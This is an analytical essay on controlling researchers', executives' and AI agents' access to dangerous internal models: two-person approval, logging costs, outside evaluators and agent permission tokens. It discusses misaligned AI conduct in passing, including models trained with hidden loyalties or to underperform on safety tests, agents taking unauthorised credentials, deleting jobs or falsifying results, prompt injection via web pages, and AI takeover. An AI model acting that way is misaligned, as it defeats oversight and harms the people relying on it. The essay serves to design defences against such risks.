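| Condition | Evidence for it | Position of the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Primed medicine checks had no clear benefit; the Minot checkers shared one wrong belief | Weak if the researcher supplies the only account of the session |
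| Knowledge | Nuclear teams must be able to recognise a wrong step | Good on the experiment, but poor on what the researcher will type |
| Time | Hasty code reviews went with more defects | Probably enough for one planned request; doubtful late at night |
| Few requests | Testers caught fewer dangerous commands as requests piled up | Good if only the riskiest sessions need approval |
| Freedom to refuse | Pressure on a lone maintainer helped the XZ attacker | Uncertain if the requester is senior or a close friend |

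A company can improve most of these with software that picks an approver from another team, limits how many requests each person gets, and hides from the requester who refused. The gap in knowledge is harder to close, because someone who approves a conversation beforehand can't know exactly what it will contain.

For the 11 p.m. session, the colleague could still check whether the experiment needs a helpful-only model, whether the model needs tools, whether four hours is reasonable and whether the log is running. These checks would catch many careless requests and some clumsily dishonest ones, but not a well-prepared lie.

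A laboratory could grant the first 30 minutes on the basis of the plan, then have a colleague read the transcript before extending the session to four hours. The colleague would be judging actual prompts, as a code reviewer judges actual code. This should work reasonably well against distillation or a long search for a working attack method. It would come too late to stop someone who needed a single answer and asked for it in the first five minutes.

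The two-person rule would close that gap only if the second person understood the subject and watched throughout. That seems a reasonable use of an expert's time for a few sessions a year with a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but it isn't realistic for everyday work.

### Misuse, deterrence and stolen accounts

A second person might stop a malicious researcher, discourage one from trying, or block an outsider who has taken over a researcher's account. The evidence for these benefits differs a lot.

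The evidence is weakest that a second approver would stop a determined researcher whose request looks plausible. None of the studies of nurses or programmers measured this directly, and their results on honest errors aren't encouraging. Approval can still prevent misuse when the request itself looks wrong, as it would have if Alzabarah had needed to request approval for his lookups at Twitter.

The evidence for deterrence is stronger, but most of it concerns records and review rather than prior approval. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to alert managers to suspicious transactions. Theft by staff fell by about a fifth, although nobody had to approve a sale beforehand. A waiter who pockets cash has different motives from someone seeking a weapon, so the size of the effect won't carry over to AI misuse. An approver may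 add some deterrence by taking an interest in the work and asking the next morning how it went. No published study seems to have separated that effect from the effect of logging.

The case for requiring a second person is strongest for stolen accounts, although it rests more on how the check works than on trials. The approver can ask the colleague whether they made the request, and the real researcher can answer in seconds. This check is narrow enough for a busy person to do properly, and it doesn't require the approver to guess the colleague's intentions or know the future prompts.

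Requiring a second person's approval fails if the attacker also controls the approver's account. In February 2016, thieves used Bangladesh Bank's systems to send 35 fraudulent orders for nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. SWIFT, the network that carries such orders, later warned its customers that attackers had obtained valid credentials for creating, approving and submitting payment messages. Separate creation and approval steps offered no protection against attackers who had the credentials for both. The thieves got away with $81 million, and would have taken about $20 million more if a bank along the route had not queried a payment with "foundation" misspelled.

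A careful identity check would protect a laboratory better than a second click in the same system. The approver should use a separate device and contact the researcher in person or on a number they already have, because an intruder can answer a chat message from the stolen account. If the researcher didn't make the request, the approver will know that someone else is using the account.

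## What approval and logging cost researchers

When an approver phones a colleague to confirm a request, the call takes each of them a minute or two. That hardly matters once a week, but it adds up in a laboratory where hundreds of people use internal models all day. No AI company seems to have published a measurement of how much approval slows its researchers. Anthropic has disclosed some partial information, and hospitals have decades of experience with staff who need sensitive records quickly.

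### Where the time goes

How much a delay disrupts research depends on the work. A researcher who asks on Monday for a session on Tuesday loses almost nothing. But a researcher who has just seen a strange reply may want to put the same question to a helpful-only version at once, and may have forgotten what they were going to try next by the time someone approves the request. Approval could take until morning if they ask at eleven at night.

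The effects of interruptions are harder to measure. Gloria Mark and colleagues found in 2008 that people interrupted during an office task finished it faster than people left alone, with no drop in quality, but felt more stress and frustration. A company that only timed its approvals would miss the added stress and frustration.

Reviewing requests also takes approvers' time, and the best-qualified approvers are often senior researchers with little to spare. The clearest disclosed case of an overloaded review process involves training rather than access. In spring 2026 Anthropic was building practice environments for its models faster than it could check them, and a person had to review each one that software flagged. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month while it rebuilt the process. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, so the freeze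 was probably worthwhile. Some reviewers had also been dismissing correct warnings as false alarms.

Requiring approval will stop some experiments from being run, since a 12-minute approval could easily put someone off a 10-minute experiment. In an Anthropic survey from before Mythos Preview, engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work, and said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work it helped with. Taken at face value, about 16% of all their work (0.60 × 0.27) was done only because Claude made it easy enough to try. Most of this work presumably doesn't need a dangerous model, so 16% is closer to an upper bound than an estimate of how much work would be lost. The loss would also be hard to detect, because researchers don't submit requests for experiments they have decided to skip.

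Stricter security might also drive people away. Thiergart (2025) co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, she said it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert to work beside the machines. She also thought US security clearances were too slow for an industry that employs so many foreigners. A few approvals a week seem unlikely to make anyone resign, but compulsory relocation might. No company has published how many researchers it has lost to security rules.

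### What logs cost

A server can record a session without delaying the researcher, and storing the logs is cheap. Suppose 500 researchers each produce 50 million tokens a day, including their agents' output. At about four bytes per token, that is 100 gigabytes a day, or 36.5 terabytes a year. Storing a full year's logs at $0.02 per gigabyte per month would cost about $730 a month.

Reading the logs costs far more than storing them. If a reviewing model costs $1 per million tokens, checking all 25 billion tokens would cost $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year. A laboratory could afford this, but the expense helps explain why companies store much more than they review.

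Logs also reduce researchers' privacy somewhat, which is the strongest argument for free research access, and they give thieves a new target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from the same task force, counts a model's outputs among the assets a laboratory must protect, because an attacker could use them to distil or reverse-engineer the model. If 500 researchers each held four sessions a day, a complete log would contain 10,000 transcripts of such outputs after five days, roughly the minimum in Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack.

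The log would also contain the researchers' ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation, keeping each team's secrets from other teams, as the central principle for protecting research secrets. Storing every team's prompts in one place works against this. A laboratory could keep separate logs with separate keys, but investigators would then find it harder to follow an attacker who moves between teams.

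### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has 500 researchers who each work eight hours and make four requests a day. Assume each request takes 12 minutes of staff time: three for the researcher to write it, four for the approver to check it, and five the researcher loses to waiting and resuming work.

The 2,000 daily requests take 400 of the 4,000 hours worked each day. If only one request in twenty needs approval, the total falls to 20 hours.

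| Share of requests that need approval | Requests a day | Total cost in hours | Share of working time | Approvers' part of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 400 | 10% | 133 hours |
| One in five | 400 | 80 | 2% | 27 hours |
| One in twenty | 100 | 20 | 0.5% | 7 hours |

The laboratory needs the equivalent of about 17 full-time approvers under the strictest rule, while one person could almost handle all the requests under the loosest. If the other 95% of requests are for models no riskier than public ones, the extra 380 hours a day would add very little safety.

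A few requests can take much longer than the average. Suppose five of the 100 requests arrive at night and wait eight hours each. Their combined delay is 40 hours, twice the total time shown in the table for all 100 requests. Much of that delay is harmless because researchers can sleep or use another model while they wait, but the researchers affected will probably complain the most.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

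In May 2025 Anthropic described stricter rules for changing code in repositories that hold model weights and security systems. Some changes needed additional reviews, programmers had to sign their work cryptographically, and designated teams owned the most critical parts. The company said it had done this "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". Claude helped review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, which probably saved time.

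This is encouraging but limited, because Anthropic gave no figure and did not explain how it had judged the effect. The remark was also only about code review. Anthropic described two-party approval for access to weights in the same document but made no similar statement about it. About 5.2% of its employees then worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need.

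The largest disclosed disruption came a year later, in April 2026, when Anthropic prioritized security over other work, including research where necessary. According to The Next Web, an eleven-month lapse in the company's biological filters ended the same month. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers were away for three months on average, their reassignment alone took about 38 person-years (150 × 0.25).

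But this effort went toward catching up on security in general. Besides reducing standing access to weights, staff blocked outbound traffic from computing clusters, retired old systems and tightened the environments where programs run. Anthropic did not say how much of the effort went into access controls or how much research it delayed. The effort was also temporary, whereas approvals take up time every day.

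Anthropic has come closer to measuring a daily burden in its work on isolated research environments, which have no connection to outside networks. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on other security improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes and was running workloads in them "to test what productivity cost they'll incur".

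The company has not published the results. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, so it presumably considers the burden acceptable for that purpose. The prototypes lacked the physical security that a full version would need, so any figure from them would leave out the burden that security adds.

The same update says Anthropic stopped routinely running an extra oversight process on a sample of its training data because the process had found nothing that existing reviews missed. A laboratory could sensibly look for unhelpful approval steps in a similar way, by counting how often approvers refuse or change each type of request. However, a step with no refusals might still be deterring bad requests.

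### Evidence from other laboratories and security specialists

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed less. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework acknowledged that stronger protections might slow innovation, but gave no estimate. Several Anthropic employees, OpenAI's chief information security officer and someone who used to hold that post at Google DeepMind contributed to the task force's draft standard, which notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

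Thiergart and colleagues propose "weight enclaves", isolated areas for any system with direct access to the weights of the most sensitive models. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and researchers must have their code tested and signed before it runs there. Outside the enclaves, but still on a network cut off from the outside world, they can try code that has not had full human review, as long as it runs on confined machines with few privileges.

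This arrangement spares much ordinary research but could slow some safety researchers. The draft places mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, inside the enclaves because it requires direct access to weights. People in that field often write new code as soon as they see a result. If each new script has to wait for testing and a signature, they may try far fewer ideas in a day.

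In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the burden on researchers to grow with the level of protection. Levels 1 and 2 would impose little burden, level 3 would noticeably limit how people work, and levels 4 and 5 would reshape the organisation. Level 4 rules out AI coding assistants that run on outside servers and allows remote work only from approved fixed locations. Level 5 includes living quarters on site. The report gives no percentage for lost productivity. Of the 20 participants in the expert workshop behind it, only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the report is better evidence about security than about what researchers would lose.

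Others are more pessimistic. Thiergart said in her talk that the extreme compartmentalisation common in US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on protecting laboratories from states, argues that such security would greatly slow safety and capabilities research, and that many people in AI underestimate the effect.

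These warnings are about defences against the most capable governments, so they don't describe the burden of asking a colleague to approve a session with a helpful-only model. In the RAND framework, temporary privileges belong to level 3, where the burden is noticeable but a company can still work in a recognisable way.

A company can also prepare burdensome controls before it needs them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo accepts that speed and security conflict, and recommends building the tools in advance without necessarily turning them all on. The task force similarly aims for a laboratory to be able to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. This keeps the daily burden on researchers low for now, but an insider who acts before the new controls are turned on faces only the older ones.

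### How hospital overrides became routine

Many hospitals let staff authorise themselves to open patient records in urgent cases and check for abuse afterwards. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, write that hospitals avoid stricter controls because a doctor who can't open a record may make a fatal mistake. They add that self-authorisation produces so much varied data that people struggle to judge by hand which access was legitimate.

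In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on this kind of access. They concluded that staff used it too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. Nobody could realistically audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and staff had often chosen a ready-made reason or typed something uninformative.

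Rostad and Edsberg could use the informative reasons to work out how the hospital might meet the same needs through ordinary permissions. Frequent overrides may therefore mean that the normal rules don't fit the work, and punishing people for overriding them wouldn't fix that.

Nurses can similarly bypass second-person approval at the cabinets that dispense medicines on hospital wards. A pharmacist normally verifies an order before the nurse takes the drug, but an override skips this step. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on the cabinets, found many studies of unnecessary overrides. Possible causes included poor training, confusion about when the rules allowed an override, and queues at the cabinet. Suggested remedies included prompt prescribing by doctors and linking overrides to a medical reason so that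 administrators could identify recurring problems.

People also get around controls that have no official override. Ross Koppel and colleagues (2015) described clinicians who put foam cups over the sensors meant to log them out when they walked away. On some teams, the most junior member had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard so that sessions would not time out.

Researchers might do much the same. Someone who expects a long wait could request a four-hour session every morning in case they need it, leave it open over lunch, or let a colleague type a question into it, in which case the log would name the wrong person. Researchers seldom have a hospital's reasons for needing emergency access, so a laboratory can refuse more overrides, but they will still find workarounds if the ordinary route is slow.

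Evidence from one hospital suggests that reviewing access afterwards can work with very little burden on staff. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* reports that over seven months in 2018, a monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened patients' records without permission. The hospital emailed 219 of them a warning the same night and sent nothing to the other 225. About 2% of the warned employees did it again, compared with about 40% of the others.

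Nobody had to wait for that check. But a warning is more likely to stop a curious employee than one who planned the misuse. The hospital also had a fairly clear test for unauthorised access, because it knew who was treating each patient. IMY, Sweden's privacy authority, considers hospital log checks ineffective unless reviewers have guidance on what may count as unauthorised access. A laboratory would have to write such guidance for questions to a model, where the same question can be part of a safety test or an attack. Tying each session to a registered experiment would help reviewers tell the two apart.

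### Cheaper designs and what they give up

A laboratory can approve a whole project instead of each session. In the worked example, 100 approvals a day take about 400 hours over a 20-workday month. If those sessions belong to 50 projects, and a thorough review of each project takes two hours of people's time, the monthly total falls to 100 hours. The review may also be better, since people tend to pay more attention to a plan than to a long run of small requests.

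When approval covers a whole project, the laboratory no longer checks each session. An attacker who steals a researcher's account in the first week can use the model until the approval expires, and an honest researcher can drift into questions that nobody considered when the project was approved. A quick identity check at the start of each session would prevent most use of stolen accounts, and reading a few transcripts halfway through the project would help catch drift.

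Keeping several approvers on call reduces waiting. Suppose the 100 requests arrive at random over ten hours, and the time to check each one varies randomly around an average of four minutes. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of eight minutes with one approver on duty but only about 30 seconds with two, though the second would be idle most of the time. A company with offices in several time zones could also cover the night this way.

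But an on-call approver may not know the researcher or the subject, and is then less likely to notice that a request is out of character. A larger pool also contains more accounts for an attacker to steal. If each account has a 2% chance of going bad in a year, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one going bad rises from about 10% in a pool of five to 33% in a pool of 20. Having software assign approvers reduces this risk, because an attacker with one approver's account can't choose when that approver is assigned.

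Setting access tiers by model and safeguard saves the most time in the worked example. A laboratory might require approval for access to a helpful-only model or an agent that can change training systems, but only log access to a model about to go on sale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that stronger protection for the riskiest internal models would also let a company test stricter rules on a small scale before extending them.

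The saving depends on putting each model in the right tier. A new model may turn out to be more dangerous than its early tests suggested, and researchers can use it without a second person's approval until someone moves it to a higher tier. Someone with a stolen account can also use every lower-tier model without approval. Nevo suggests limiting what different interfaces can do, for example by capping how much data passes through them and allowing the most flexible access to sensitive material only on isolated networks. Such limits make it harder to copy weights or collect thousands of replies, but they won't block one short, dangerous answer.

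Sealed logs reduce the loss of privacy by preventing managers from browsing their staff's conversations. The company records every session in full, and an automated reviewer reads the transcript before it is encrypted. People can open a transcript only if the reviewer flags it or an investigation requires it, and two custodians must each supply part of the key.

This removes the chance that a colleague will happen to notice something odd, and any session the reviewer wrongly clears may never be opened. False alarms also reduce the privacy it offers. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of 2,000 daily sessions, custodians will open 20 innocent ones a day. In tests by Yeng and colleagues on simulated hospital logs, the best methods were right in 65.5% to 99.8% of the cases they flagged, depending on how the researchers set up the task. Opening a small random sample of sessions would catch some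 of the reviewer's mistakes but would reduce privacy further, and the company should tell its staff so.

Researchers are more likely to accept these designs if they have helped test them. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short essay, recommends giving engineers an early version of a secure way to reach model weights, then letting them return to the old method when they complain of too much friction while the security team improves the new one. The essay argues that waiting until security becomes critical would hurt productivity more, because engineers would then have to use whatever the company could build quickly. A laboratory could also introduce approval in half of its comparable teams first, then compare how many experiments each half starts, finishes and abandons. Publishing those numbers would reveal little to an attacker.

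## Who approves requests from executives and AI agents?

The designs so far depend on a colleague who is free to refuse a request and has time to read it. A chief executive can overrule or dismiss that colleague. An AI agent may take thousands of actions a day, far more than a colleague could read.

### How a leader could misuse a model

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of what a leader might do. Its argument starts from the premise that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall, and engineers can resign or call a journalist. If AI systems did all their work, whoever controlled the systems would no longer need these people and could ignore their objections.

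A company's leader could get this control by training models to put one person's orders above everyone else's. The leader could also train a model to have a hidden loyalty, meaning that it secretly serves one person while appearing to serve its users. Or the leader could keep the best model from everyone else and use its skill at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

A hidden loyalty would be the hardest of these to detect. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of the company's researchers with AI systems that follow orders, and tells those systems to build the loyalty into the next model. That model helps train its successor and passes the loyalty on. A few generations later, the company sells a version to an army. The executive could also order the model to do badly on safety tests so that outsiders underestimate it, and no other human would need to know about any of this.

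Nobody could have done this when the paper appeared in April 2025. Forethought acknowledges that its argument requires far more capable systems than existed then. Researchers had trained models to deceive users, but the deception was easy to discover, and the training took so much work that colleagues would probably have noticed. This may change if AI can do the work of whole research teams, which Anthropic considers plausible as soon as early 2027.

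The argument complicates the usual advice, which Stix and colleagues share, that fewer people should use a model as it becomes more dangerous. Davidson and his co-authors warn that such limits may not apply to a chief executive, who could demand an unmonitored account by citing productivity or legal liability. A company that restricts access to protect itself against a rogue virologist might then give its leader a monopoly on the model. It can reduce both risks by limiting who can use the model and letting many people see what those users do with it.

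### The paper's recommendations and its critics

The paper recommends security that protects against even the most senior insiders. Staff could use a model without safeguards only through an interface that logs and monitors them, or with permission from several people. Reviewers would compare the logs with each person's official duties, which might reveal, for example, a finance director fine-tuning a frontier model. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more signatures, because they could give a model the loyalties that are hardest to detect. If a company kept a powerful capability to itself, it would share the logs with several trusted parties, such as its board, auditors and legislators from more than one political party.

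The paper also suggests computing a hash of the weights immediately after training and storing it in several places. If someone later alters the weights, their hash will no longer match the stored one. Comparing hashes can't detect a loyalty that someone added during training, so the paper recommends that auditors examine the training data and, ideally, the code and its revision history.

Forethought concedes that a leader who wanted to seize power might remove these safeguards. But it argues that a government can't rewrite its AI supplier's terms by itself, that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control, and that many leaders might try to seize power only if they happened to get an easy opportunity. The last point is the most useful to a laboratory. A chief executive who has no plans to misuse a model gives up little by agreeing now to need a second person's approval,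 and would find it awkward to demand the removal of that requirement later.

Sharing dangerous capabilities more widely could also increase ordinary misuse, so the paper recommends different access for different capabilities. It recommends sharing strategic advice widely, giving hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems, and putting weapons research under the oversight of several government bodies. Virology is harder, because every additional user adds some risk. For a model with dangerous virology capabilities, sharing the logs is probably better than sharing access, although the logs contain the same hazardous answers. An outside holder of the logs might therefore see who used the model and when, but open the transcripts only with good reason.

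Anyone who tried to take over a country with AI would have to give AI systems enormous power and remove most of the people who could check them. A system with hidden aims of its own could then take power from the plotter. Some critics consider a human coup less worrying than AI systems seizing power for themselves, because the AI would at least have obeyed a human, but this assumes the plotter stays in charge.

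### Why a subordinate is a weak approver

In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy also refused and left. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order that evening.

A chief executive could also ask one approver after another until someone agrees. Even if each of five senior managers has a 60% chance of refusing an improper request, the chance that at least one agrees is about 92% (1 − 0.6⁵). Software that assigns the approver prevents this only if the executive can't change the software, the list of approvers or the rule. Changes to the approval system therefore need consent from someone the executive doesn't manage.

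Most executives would not need to threaten anyone to get a request approved. Subordinates know who sets their pay, and because nearly all requests from executives are legitimate, an approver with doubts has little evidence to support those doubts. An executive can also cite facts that the approver cannot check, such as confidential talks with a government.

A refusal can still do some good. The events of 1973 caused a public outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency, but only because the public learned of them almost at once. For a refusal at a laboratory to have a similar effect, someone outside management would have to see the record of it. In March 2026 Anthropic updated its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting those who report them, adding reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach. This could help an approver who thinks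 an executive is breaking the safety policy. But a demand for an unlogged session might not count as a breach, since the company has published no general rule against such sessions.

### Outside holders of a veto or the logs

The table compares four bodies that could approve executives' requests or hold the records of their sessions.

| Body | What it could see | What it could block | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
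| Board or trust | Briefings, plus session logs if the company shares them | Individual sessions, if the rules say so; a board can also dismiss the executive | Members may rely on management for information and struggle to judge technical requests |
| Internal audit | Access systems, logs and staff | Nothing directly; it reports to the board | Auditors need broad access and may still depend on the company for their salaries |
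| Embedded evaluators | Training, decisions, staff and internal tools | Nothing, unless a law or contract gives them a veto | The company may choose and remove them; their accounts are also targets for thieves |
| Government body | Whatever the law entitles it to see | Sessions, training or release, depending on the law | Officials could use the logs or the veto to gain power over the models |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could take on this role. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company and would eventually choose a majority of its directors. In April 2026 it also gave the Trust regular briefings and the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. The trustees see the unredacted version of the company's safety roadmap, as do the board and all full-time employees.

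The Trust may therefore notice a problem that develops over months, but it has no published role in approving individual sessions. If the chief executive opened a helpful-only model, the trustees would probably find out only if someone at the company chose to tell them.

The power to choose directors can also be hard to use. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's board used its clear authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Refusing one session would be a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, so a board or trust might be more willing to take it. Two directors or trustees could take turns on call for a short list of requests that executives should rarely need to make, such as using a helpful-only model,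 fine-tuning a frontier model or exempting an account from logging.

Internal auditors would be better at finding sessions that nobody approved. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board and is meant to have unrestricted access to internal information. The team could check who can access unreleased models, whether the logs capture the right interactions, and how people override controls. For example, an auditor could list every session from an executive's account and confirm that each has an approval and a complete transcript.

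Gomez and colleagues expect audits of access and logging to stay valid longer than tests of a model's behaviour, because the controls change more slowly. Ordinary IT auditors could do much of the work. Auditors who see technical information become a security risk, so Gomez and colleagues consider clean rooms and time-limited access for them. Auditors should not also approve sessions, because they would later have to audit their own decisions. Gomez and colleagues also cite Schuett, who warned that genuine independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

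### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to place outside evaluators inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe models during training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for this access: many risks depend on a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo has an interest in making this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

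The arrangement has already begun. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team has company equipment and workspace.

METR's first assessment from inside Anthropic covered how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The evaluators did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and took no payment. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have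 crossed its early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had not concluded.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But the company can remove confidential evidence from what METR publishes. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers now have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

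Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and because the company can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR could not check Anthropic the way a government regulator can check a bank.

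This criticism is fair if METR's job is to stop Anthropic from doing something, but weaker if its job is to find things out and tell the public. Adding evaluators would reduce the dependence on METR, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, so outsiders will want to know who pays whom. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report. It plans to publish a policy proposal on these questions by 15 December.

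Embedded evaluators could help oversee executives without having a veto. The logging system could send them a live copy of the record for every executive account, and they could confirm publicly each month that the copy was complete. An executive could still open a session alone, but could not secretly delete the record or switch off the logging.

A government body could do more, because a company can't dismiss it. One bill before Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies give relevant agencies information about a model's abilities and safeguards before using it internally, and suggest that companies might get access to energy or better security in return. But Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and a single agency that held both the logs and the veto could help them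 do it. A law could reduce this danger by also giving the logs to legislators from several parties.

### Whose authority an agent carries

Executives make few requests, so a trustee could plausibly read them all. Agents are different because they may work for hours and start other agents. The simplest arrangement is to run an agent under the account of the person who started it, with all of that person's permissions. The log then shows a responsible human, but the agent often has far more access than it needs. For example, an agent told to tidy a folder could also cancel jobs, read three datasets and use a helpful-only model if the researcher who started it can do those things.

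Someone else may also be able to exploit those permissions. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) that could write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user who had no permission to change a billing file in that directory told the compiler to save its debugging output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. An AI agent with an employee's permissions can make the same mistake by following instructions hidden in a web page.

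Each agent should therefore have its own identity, linked to a human owner and to the agent that started it. It should have no more permissions than the agent that started it. A method that Arnar Birgisson and colleagues published in 2014 can enforce this limit.

1. A server issues a token, a digital pass, and signs it with a secret key.
2. An agent that holds the token adds a restriction, such as "read only" or "until 3 a.m.".
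3. It computes a new signature from the restriction and the old signature, and gives the new token to a helper agent.
4. The server recomputes the chain of signatures from its secret key to check that the token is valid.

The helper can add restrictions but can't remove them, because it can't recover the earlier signature. An agent can therefore delegate work safely without asking a person each time, as long as it doesn't hand over its own broader token. The server should cap the total number of helpers and their combined computing use, since a thousand agents with narrow permissions can still do a lot together.

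### Approving a task instead of each action

Suppose 500 researchers each have agents that take a total of 2,000 actions a day, such as running a command or editing a file. Checking all one million actions at five seconds each would take about 1,400 hours, a full working day for roughly 174 people. These reviewers would also catch fewer dangerous commands as the requests piled up.

A person can instead approve the whole task, and software can then check each action against the terms. For an agent that will fine-tune a small model, the grant might specify:

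- **Scope:** the experiment, the one dataset the agent may read and the one folder it may change
- **Permissions:** no internet access, no changes to safeguards or logging, and no power to cancel jobs that the agent did not start
- **Duration:** six hours, with at most ten helper agents and a fixed amount of computing

If the agent tries to do anything else, the server blocks it and the agent has to ask for a new approval. When the six hours end, or when anyone stops the task, all the helpers lose their permissions too. The limit on cancelling jobs would have prevented the deletions by Anthropic's unmonitored agents if the servers had enforced it against every helper.

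At 100 such tasks a day, the approvers' work falls to about seven hours, as in the earlier example. Researchers will be tempted to ask for broad grants so that their agents don't stop overnight. Software can limit this by comparing what each grant allowed with what the agent used, then suggesting a narrower grant next time.

An agent can still do harm within the access it was granted. It might falsify the results in the folder it is allowed to change, and every action would look permitted. The company still needs a log of the agent's work and a person or system to review it.

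### Can a model be the second party?

A model can review a million actions without fatigue and read a long transcript before deciding on the next step, which makes it a good filter. It is much less convincing as an independent second party, especially if it is a copy of the model that made the request.

Two copies of a model share the same weights and therefore many blind spots. If each copy wrongly approves 10% of dangerous actions, and four-fifths of those mistakes come from shared blind spots, the pair would wrongly approve about 8%, compared with 1% for two independent approvers. If an executive had built a hidden loyalty into the model, the problem would be worse, because the executive would also control the approver.

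A model from another developer would probably share fewer weaknesses with the agent, but the laboratory might have to send its secrets to a competitor. The laboratory could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, but that model may be too weak to understand what a stronger agent is doing. One of the laboratory's own older models may also be too weak, and it may have produced some of the newer model's training data.

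Approval software can also count two accounts as two parties. An agent that controls both can make a request from one and approve it from the other, and the log will show two names. Agents in this year's incidents took credentials that nobody had given them, so a laboratory should not assume that an agent will stay within its own account. The software should reject an approval if both accounts trace to the same human owner or parent agent. Human approvers should confirm by touching a hardware key, which an agent can't do through software.

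A sensible policy would let a model refuse an action or refer it to a person, but not give final approval for the riskiest actions, such as copying weights, removing safeguards, switching off logs and creating accounts with new permissions. If the model referred 1% of 2,000 daily tasks to people and each review took four minutes, the reviews would take 80 minutes a day.

Davidson and his co-authors also suggest training models to require approval from several people before helping with research that could produce hidden loyalties or models without safeguards. This would be a check on the chief executive as well as on junior staff, and a model, unlike an employee, could not lose its salary for refusing. But the executive could ask for a version without this restriction, so making or using one should require a signature from outside the company's management.
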